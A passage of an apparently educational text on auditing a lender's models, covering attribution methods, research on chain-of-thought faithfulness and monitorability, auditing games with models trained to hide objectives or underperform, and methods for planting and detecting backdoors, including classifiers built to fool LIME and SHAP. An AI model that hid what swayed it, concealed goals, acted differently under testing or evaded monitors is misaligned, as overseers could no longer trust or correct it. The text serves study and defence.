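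A readable model can still be biased. In the earlier postcode example, the rule "Decline applicants from the south" was easy to read, but it turned away 80% of group B. Reading the rule shows which inputs the model uses, but not whether they are proxies for something else, such as group membership. A lender whose model is too large to read needs another way to explain its decisions.

### Shapley values

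*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known way to divide the credit is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for splitting a payoff among players who earned it together.

Suppose a neural network gives each application an approval score between 0 and 1. A typical applicant scores 0.40, and the applicant whose result needs explaining scores 0.90. The explanation program mixes the two applications and records the network's score for each mixture.

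| Income taken from | Postcode taken from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | Typical applicant | 0.40 |
| This applicant | Typical applicant | 0.60 |
| Typical applicant | This applicant | 0.50 |
| This applicant | This applicant | 0.90 |

Together the two inputs raise the score by 0.50, but how much each one adds depends on the order. If the program changes the income first, income adds 0.20 and the postcode then adds 0.30. If it changes the postcode first, the postcode adds 0.10 and income then adds 0.40. The Shapley value is the average of what an input adds over every possible order:

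income: (0.20 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.30

postcode: (0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.20

The values always sum to the difference between the explained score and the baseline, here 0.50. This applicant's income adds twice as much to the score in this postcode as it would in a typical one, but "income: 0.30" doesn't show this.

A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ mixtures to score, which is over a million for 20 inputs. *SHAP*, a popular program for this, therefore scores only a sample of them.

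### How the baseline changes the answer

Instead of comparing the applicant with a typical one, the lender could use as the baseline a neighbour with a typical income, who scores 0.50. The difference to explain is then 0.40, and the explanation attributes all of it to income because the postcodes are the same. If the baseline is someone with the same income in a typical postcode, who scores 0.60, the explanation attributes the whole difference of 0.30 to the postcode.

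| Baseline | Credit to income | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Neighbour with a typical income | 0.40 | 0 |
| Same income, typical postcode | 0 | 0.30 |

All three calculations are correct, but they use different baselines. A lender that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could compare every applicant with someone from the same postcode, and the postcode would always get zero credit. An attribution therefore means little unless the lender also states the baseline.

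### Catching an accidental pattern

Attribution is most useful for finding inputs that affect a model's output but shouldn't. For a photograph, a program can give each part of the image a share of the credit and display the shares as a heat map. In a 2017 case, such a map showed that an image classifier was recognising many horses by a copyright tag in the corner, which often appeared on horse photographs in its training data. The lender's model made the same kind of mistake when it learned to treat capital letters as a sign of low risk. An attribution that gave credit to capitals would have revealed this before the new form arrived.

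An attribution could show that a lender's model relies heavily on postcodes, but a reviewer would still need to know which ethnic groups live where to realise that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

### A biased classifier that looked innocent

A dishonest developer can exploit the way attribution methods work to hide a model's bias. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender but produced innocent-looking explanations under LIME and SHAP, the two most popular attribution methods. SHAP replaces some of an application's inputs with values typical of other applicants. LIME makes many copies of the application with random noise added to every input, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Either method can create applications that no real person would send, such as one from a 22-year-old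 with 35 years in the same job.

The researchers trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, and then combined two rules:

decision = biased rule, if the record looks real

decision = innocent rule, if the record looks altered

Real people mostly got the biased rule. The explanation program, which sent mostly altered records, described the innocent one.

The team tried this on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and 1,994 American communities. For the loans, the biased rule used only gender, and the innocent rule used only loan payments as a share of income. The table shows how often the innocent input replaced the sensitive one as the most important.

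| Records | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |
| Florida defendants | 100% | 84% |
| American communities | 100% | 100% |

SHAP was harder to fool when the innocent rule used two inputs. The attack then removed race from first place in only 67% of the Florida cases and 71% of the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that Shapley values sum to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several inputs. Fooling SHAP also made the classifier less biased. On real loan applicants, the version built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule only 80% of the time, while the version built to fool LIME always agreed with it.

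The attack depends on a good detector. When Slack and colleagues used a poor one, both methods ranked race first again, so one defence is to make the altered records more realistic so that they are harder to detect. Later researchers have worked on this defence, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another against the same attack. The 2019 figures apply to the standard versions of the two programs at that time and may not hold for improved ones.

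An auditor could have caught this bias without relying on any explanation, by comparing the classifier's decisions for men and women on real applications. The classifier can pass that test only if its decisions are no longer biased.

### What would have to change

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision, such as "we would have approved the loan if your income had been higher". The lender can calculate one exactly from the two-weight formula. The 10% cutoff corresponds to z ≈ −2.2, so the applicant with z = −1.5 would have been approved with debts of 32% of yearly income instead of 50%, or with 12 years in the job instead of five. If the model is opaque, a program can search for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the changed application.

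A true counterfactual can still mislead, because there are usually several and the lender chooses which one to send. It could tell a declined applicant in the south that lower debts would have got them the loan, and leave out that a northern postcode would also have been enough. Fraudsters can also use counterfactuals to learn how to get approved.

Asking a language model for its own counterfactual is riskier, because the model may not test its suggestion. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on two requirements. A counterfactual is *valid* if the model changes its decision when it sees the altered input in a new context, and *minimal* if no smaller change would work. In one task, a model judged from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected its answer for all 1,920 combinations,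 so they knew exactly where the decision changed.

When the models could suggest any change, 97% of their counterfactuals on this task were valid, but the changes were often much too large. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 model often answered with the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the counterfactuals were valid. If the lender's letters were equally unreliable, nearly two in three applicants who made the suggested change and reapplied would be declined again.

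The failures don't seem to come from unstable decisions. The team reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of that model's failed counterfactuals failed with every wording. Newer models may do better, but the lender doesn't have to rely on that because it can test each suggestion on the model before sending the letter.

### Whether models mention what swayed them

A chain of thought is also an explanation, and the earlier loan study showed that it can omit an attribute that changed the decision. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic measured such omissions by planting hints. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata, that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the reason, and a faithful chain of thought would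 mention it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Rewarding the models for correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so looking thorough isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful.

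Young repeated the experiment on 12 *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. With 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted wrong answer 10,276 times. Their rate of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size predicted little of this variation, and the kind of hint mattered more.

| Source of the hinted answer | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
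|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers. An applicant who receives only the final letter may therefore learn much less than an auditor who can read the reasoning.

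These percentages depend on how they are measured as well as on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier result, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the test for whether a model had acknowledged a hint was looser. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that reporting a single percentage wrongly suggests that faithfulness is an objective quantity. For hints from a professor, two ways of classifying the same chains of thought gave 54% and 97%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

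When a model's stated reasoning doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, that doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that allowing models more computation greatly increased how often they mentioned hints, to as much as 90% in some settings. It also found that a hint can change an answer by changing the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

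### When a chain of thought is informative

A chain of thought is more revealing when a model can't reach its answer without writing out the steps. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run only on Google's Gemini models. Each model got 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly. A simple hint gave a wrong answer outright. A complex hint made the model calculate it, for example by numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after division by 4. (X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hinted answer is C.)

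With simple hints, every model silently gave the hinted answer more often than it chose that answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint usually wrote out the arithmetic.

Part of that drop may have occurred because the models ignored the complex hints or couldn't solve them. What counts as complex also differs between models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for example, could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing any steps. Models usually showed their working even when they didn't need to, but Dhoot warns that they could stop if developers trained them against a monitor. Outsiders also see only a summary of GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.8's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hints.

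How faithfully a chain of thought reflects a model's reasoning also depends on how information reaches the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, and then asked for an opinion. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. Among the answers that matched the preference, the researchers measured how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer.

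All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. The lender's agent gets most of its information through tools, which retrieve bank statements and emails. Gema and colleagues tested preferences rather than attacks, but their result suggests that a chain of thought may be a poor place to look for the influence of a hidden instruction.

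The lender may not need a complete account of the model's reasoning, only a chain of thought that lets a monitor spot a particular problem. Researchers call this property *monitorability*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that chains of thought may contain enough information for this even when they leave things out. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well, but the method isn't designed to test models that deliberately evade monitoring.

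*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that neither faithfulness nor monitorability establishes the other. In one of its case studies, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the test gave no evidence that the reasoning had helped the monitor. Reasoning can also make a monitor worse, as it did when Anthropic's monitor read Mythos 5's claims that everything around it was simulated.

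### Testing an explanation by changing the cause

Researchers usually can't observe directly what caused an output, but they can change the suspected cause and see whether the output changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this test for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short program that picks a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the program picks a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote "2 to 9". The code called its inputs "max" and "min", so the researchers suspected that the names had misled the model. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

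Because a language model's answers vary between runs, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as proof that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful. If the lender's language model writes that it declined the nurse because of a short job history, the lender can lengthen the job history, run each version of the application 30 times and compare the approval rates.

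A real cause can also fail this test if another cause would have led to the same decision. An applicant who owes a full year's income and has held a job for one year has a 71% chance of default under the two-weight formula. Halving the debts reduces this to 25%, which is still far above the cutoff, so the lender declines either way. A tester who looked only at the decision would wrongly conclude that the debts didn't matter. The tester can avoid this mistake by looking at the score or changing several inputs at once.

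Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other language models predict 18 models' decisions on cases slightly different from ones they had already decided. The predictors tried with and without the original explanation, and the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

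gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, they would close 9 of the remaining 30 percentage points, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about how the models decided. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's.

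Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

Testers can also edit the chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer only through the reasoning. If a tester cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake and the answer never changes, the model probably didn't depend on that text. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a related warning sign. When models gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, their step-by-step reasoning was often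 nearly the same.

All these tests assume that the model treats altered inputs the same way as real ones. The classifier that produced misleading explanations from LIME and SHAP was built to treat them differently, and some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The lender's safest test cases are therefore pairs of real applications that differ in little except the supposed cause.

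## Whether inspecting a model can reveal tampering

Comparing pairs of applications can show why the lender's model declined someone, but only if the tester thinks of changing the right input. With a backdoor, that means guessing a trigger that usually only the attacker knows. If the trigger is one employer from the application form's list of 5,000, a tester can find it by submitting the same application once for each employer. But if the trigger combines an employer with one of 1,000 postcodes and one of 100 endings to the loan amount, there are 500 million combinations to try. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 125 trillion possible triggers of just three tokens.

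The weights contain the backdoor whether or not the trigger is present. An auditor reading the lender's three-input formula would see a weight of −3.2 on one employer's name and ask how it got there. If the auditor also had the training data, they could find the contractor's false records, which are suspiciously alike. A neural network has no weight labelled "employer", so auditors need other ways to find out what its weights do.

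### What testing can find on its own

Testing works much better on flaws that affect ordinary inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used models that estimate a stroke patient's risk from 25 facts such as age and blood pressure, much as the lender's model estimates default risk. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk estimate that was too low for one group of patients, and mixed in eight clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models.

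Astra also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those that failed were real but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. A script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. Letting Astra see the weights of two of the networks barely improved its descriptions of them.

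The affected groups made up 6% to 13% of patients, so a broad set of queries was bound to include some of them. A backdoor's trigger can be far rarer, so such queries could miss it. Bengio and colleagues report that language models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

### Probes, features and interventions

A network's *activations* are the numbers that its nodes produce while it processes an input. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from them. The auditor collects some inputs that have the property and some that don't, records the activations for each, and fits a weighted sum:

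score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and the auditor chooses v₁ to vₙ so that inputs with the property score higher. One simple choice is the average activations for inputs with the property minus the average for inputs without it. Suppose two nodes average (2, 1) when a model is about to give a false answer and (0, 1) when it isn't. The difference is (2, 0), so the groups' average scores are 4 and 0. A new input with activations (1.8, 3) scores 3.6, which is closer to 4, so the probe classifies the upcoming answer as false.

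A probe needs labelled examples, so the auditor usually has to know what to look for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a partial exception, in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one input that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, they ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time, even when the examples used to build them gave no hint of the trigger. But a probe can detect the backdoor only when the trigger is in the input, so the lender could run one on every application but couldn't use it to clear the model in advance. Detection also gets harder when the trigger is a whole situation rather than a fixed phrase, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found for methods that read internal activity.

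A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, h, from a long list of *features*, of which only a few are active at once:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The f's are never negative, so the second term pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. The auditor then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a name, such as "government regulation". Training requires a great many activations, and the features can be hard to name or can miss what matters.

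Even an accurately named feature may accompany a behaviour without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, a researcher can set the feature to zero while the model runs and check whether the behaviour stops, or turn it up and check whether the behaviour starts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this with models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and turning some up caused it without any trigger. These interventions require a behaviour to measure, so they are most useful when an auditor already suspects one.

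### A game with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to exploit *reward models*, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

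*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders helped teams identify the objective by letting them inspect which features were active. The Marks study also introduced a method that needs no access to weights, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

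Four teams and one model are too small a sample to show how often such an audit would work, and participants can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a later game in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

### Fifty-six altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models in total. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses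 per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Another model wrote many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model set up many chats in which the target wrote the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model wrote many opening words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
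| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without access to the weights. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger training against confessing. For example, changes meant to make a model honest often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on those.

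Sparse autoencoders added little overall but made a large difference in one case. Some models were critical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. With conversation alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. In another case, features about programming competitions were a correct clue that a model was cheating on coding tests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions.

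Every model in the game had been altered, so the results can't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. A stronger auditor might make better use of the evidence. The altered models may also be too easy to audit, because their developers added each behaviour through brief extra training, which tends to leave unusually clear traces.

Szablewski and colleagues tested that last possibility. They taught small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit was about equally strong. The training method strongly affected how easily four inspection tools found a habit. Habits mixed into a model's original training were often harder to find than ones added afterwards, and habits that one model had learned from another's answers were usually much harder to find. Sparse autoencoders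 gave so little useful signal that the team left them out of its main results. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether tools that reveal planted behaviours would help as much with naturally occurring ones.

A model's own words may sometimes be the most revealing evidence of tampering. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors searched medical models for planted gender or race bias and succeeded more often with models that mentioned the bias more.

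### Searching for backdoors

The hidden behaviours in these games often appeared in ordinary conversation. A backdoor's behaviour doesn't, so detectors look for traces of the trigger.

Microsoft's scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. When given only the markers that normally begin a conversation, a backdoored model tends to reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor, often including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, picks out recurring phrases and tries each one in a prompt. A real trigger draws most of the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output almost entirely predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

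The scanner needs the model's files, and it works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model, so the scanner's first step may not always work. Their paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describes a method that trains a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then produces a ranked list of other prompts on which the two still differ. A person must read the list to judge whether the model has been tampered with. One of their models quoted Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked near the top of the list.

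Other detectors read the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly a model's fine-tuning had affected its response to each token. The raw numbers are almost useless, because fine-tuning any copy of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compared each one with several clean fine-tunes:

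standard score = (value in the suspect − average in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token has a value of 20 in the suspect model, and its values in clean models average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its standard score is 0.5. Another token has a value of 9, against an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standard score is 8, so it ranks higher despite its lower value. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

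Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for a backdoor's effect instead of its trigger. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. A script listed the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most. One row showed that the new weights favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the ending of every correct address. A language model then read this list along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The description mattered because a customer might have asked for new addresses. When the description listed the address change as intended, the language model flagged only 1 of 47 models.

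| Detector | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar's token scores | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Bulut's list of affected tokens | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from the *Compositional Threat Analysis*. Khilar's false-alarm figure depends on adjusting for how much each model had changed overall; without that adjustment, the method flagged two of the six clean models. Finding no false alarms in 13 models is also weak evidence, because the true rate could be as high as 21% by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

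Small changes to the task can make a detector useless. Bulut's method found none of 48 backdoors that came in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that many developers use instead of retraining the whole model. It also missed all 12 that changed a single character of the address. A comparison that took little compute did better. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. With this list, the same language model caught 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. The backdoors had evidently changed the models' ordinary predictions slightly, even without the trigger.

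Tampering is also harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites one detector that separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only moderately better than chance at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US research programme on tampered models, also concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read the weights of a small language model and flagged it in all 10 runs when the poisoning had happened during original training, but in only 7 of 10 when it had happened in later fine-tuning.

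Auditors who don't have a model's weights can still search for a trigger by feeding the model's answers back to it as new prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) found a trigger in 2.16% of such attempts and a false one in 0.17% of attempts on clean models. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 140 attempts would find a trigger about 95% of the time but would also raise a false alarm on about one clean model in five.

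### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose one fine-tuned model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind Bulut tested. Out of 100,000 models, the method would flag about 85 of the 100 with a backdoor and about 2,185 of the 99,900 without one. Only about one flagged model in 27 would have a backdoor, so a flag would be a reason to investigate but not to accuse the supplier.

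An auditor can also avoid false alarms by not reaching a verdict. Bulut describes a study in which two language models audited 103 public models that the researchers had not altered. One of the two auditors flagged a single model and gave no verdict on the other 102.

A clean scan is evidence only against backdoors that the scanner can detect. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 1% chance that its supplier planted a backdoor, and uses a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If the scanner can't detect half of all backdoors and finds 88% of the rest, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.56%.

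### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Some kinds of tampering may be impossible for any scanner to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company plants a backdoor and sells a service that tells applicants how to get approved, for instance by changing the last digits of the amount they ask for. The paper proves that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can reveal certain backdoors. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows, so a test with unlimited time could still succeed.

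One way to tamper with a model uses digital signatures and works on any model. The company adds a signature checker that treats part of each application as a message and the low digits of some figures as its signature. An ordinary application practically never has a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. The company can use its secret key to compute digits that form a valid signature, and the checker then changes the decision. This method requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A tester who can only submit applications will never find one that the altered model treats differently from the original. An auditor with the weights couldn't find one either, but might notice the checker.

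To hide a backdoor from someone who can read every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler kind of network:

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π × (gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

In an honestly built network, the g's and b's are fixed random numbers, and training sets only the w's. The dishonest company instead draws the g's from a rigged source, so that for one secret change to the application, k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application therefore shifts all the cosines by about half a turn, reversing all their signs and therefore the decision.

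To detect this, an auditor would have to distinguish the rigged numbers from truly random ones. That is as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption that should resist quantum computers. Nobody has proved that the problems are hard, but a fast way to solve them would also break that encryption. Inspecting the training data wouldn't help the auditor, because the company trained the network exactly as the bank asked, on the bank's own data, and tampered only with the random numbers.

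### Which models the proof covers

When the inspector has full access to the weights, the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one version for nodes that use cosines and another, under a different assumption, for a more common kind of node. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the successful searches for backdoors in language models, which have many layers and whose weights are all trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that later researchers extended the idea to language models, but only by using a method for scrambling programs that is still impractical.

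Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the cosine version, outsiders can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the secret one. They also give a stronger result for some deep networks, where the altered and unaltered networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, so an attacker could make a bad input look like a good one. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences much, and whole-number inputs.

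In all of these constructions, the attacker builds the model or chooses its random numbers. A contractor who can only supply false records is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter through the labels on training examples. If 250 labelled examples are enough to teach the victim's model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with 250 such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the victim's model. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together.

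This is of limited help to the lender, because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or not, and someone checking for an unknown backdoor has none. The proof also concerns working out the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there aren't any.

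The first example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right at least 61% of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to x + y would gain almost nothing, because the user never requests x + y directly.

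The lender could do something similar if an applicant's true risk followed a two-weight formula like the lender's. The applicant who owes half a year's income and has held a job for five years is halfway between two others, one who owes 0.3 of a year's income and has held a job for two years, and one who owes 0.7 and has held a job for eight. Their z-values are −2 and −1, which average to −1.5, the correct value for the applicant in the middle. The lender can average many such pairs without entering the applicant's exact figures, so a trigger hidden in those figures never reaches the model.

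Randomised smoothing also runs altered copies of an input through the model, made by adding noise. The 2022 paper proposed it as a defence only against backdoors triggered by changes smaller than the noise. The 2024 paper explains why it fails against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt the model's answers for every input near the chosen one, so that all the noisy copies produce the same wrong decision. The pairs of applicants are safer because they can be far from the input under attack.

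The 2022 paper also considered further training as a defense, but showed that an attacker can build a network that such training doesn't change at all. A customer could instead require the company to prove that it ran the agreed training program with random numbers it didn't choose. This proof takes a lot of computation, and it helps only if the customer already knows which program the company should run.

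Removing tampering without detecting it can work on any model, even an entirely malicious one, but only if the correct answers are close to a weighted sum, a polynomial or one of certain simple yes-or-no rules. Default risk might be close enough to one of these. The correct summary of a bank statement doesn't follow any such formula, so the lender could use this method to protect its screening model but not its language model.

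## How transparency can help attackers

Most of the audits above need a model's weights, its answers to many queries or the reasons for its decisions. Attackers can use the same information to copy a model, learn about the people in its training data or work out how to get a loan they don't qualify for.

### How one explanation reveals a simple model

Suppose, for illustration, that the lender keeps its formula secret and has added a third input, the number of payments the applicant missed last year:

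z = −3 + 4 × (debts ÷ yearly income) − 0.1 × (years in job) + 0.8 × (missed payments)

The lender sends each applicant a *gradient explanation*, which shows how fast the score changes with each input. The gradient of z is (4, −0.1, 0.8) for every applicant. These numbers are the weights, so an applicant can learn all three from a single letter.

Explaining the probability of default instead of z hardly helps. An applicant who owes half a year's income, has held a job for five years and missed one payment gets z = −0.7, or p ≈ 33%. The gradient is then

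p × (1 − p) × (4, −0.1, 0.8) ≈ (0.89, −0.022, 0.18)

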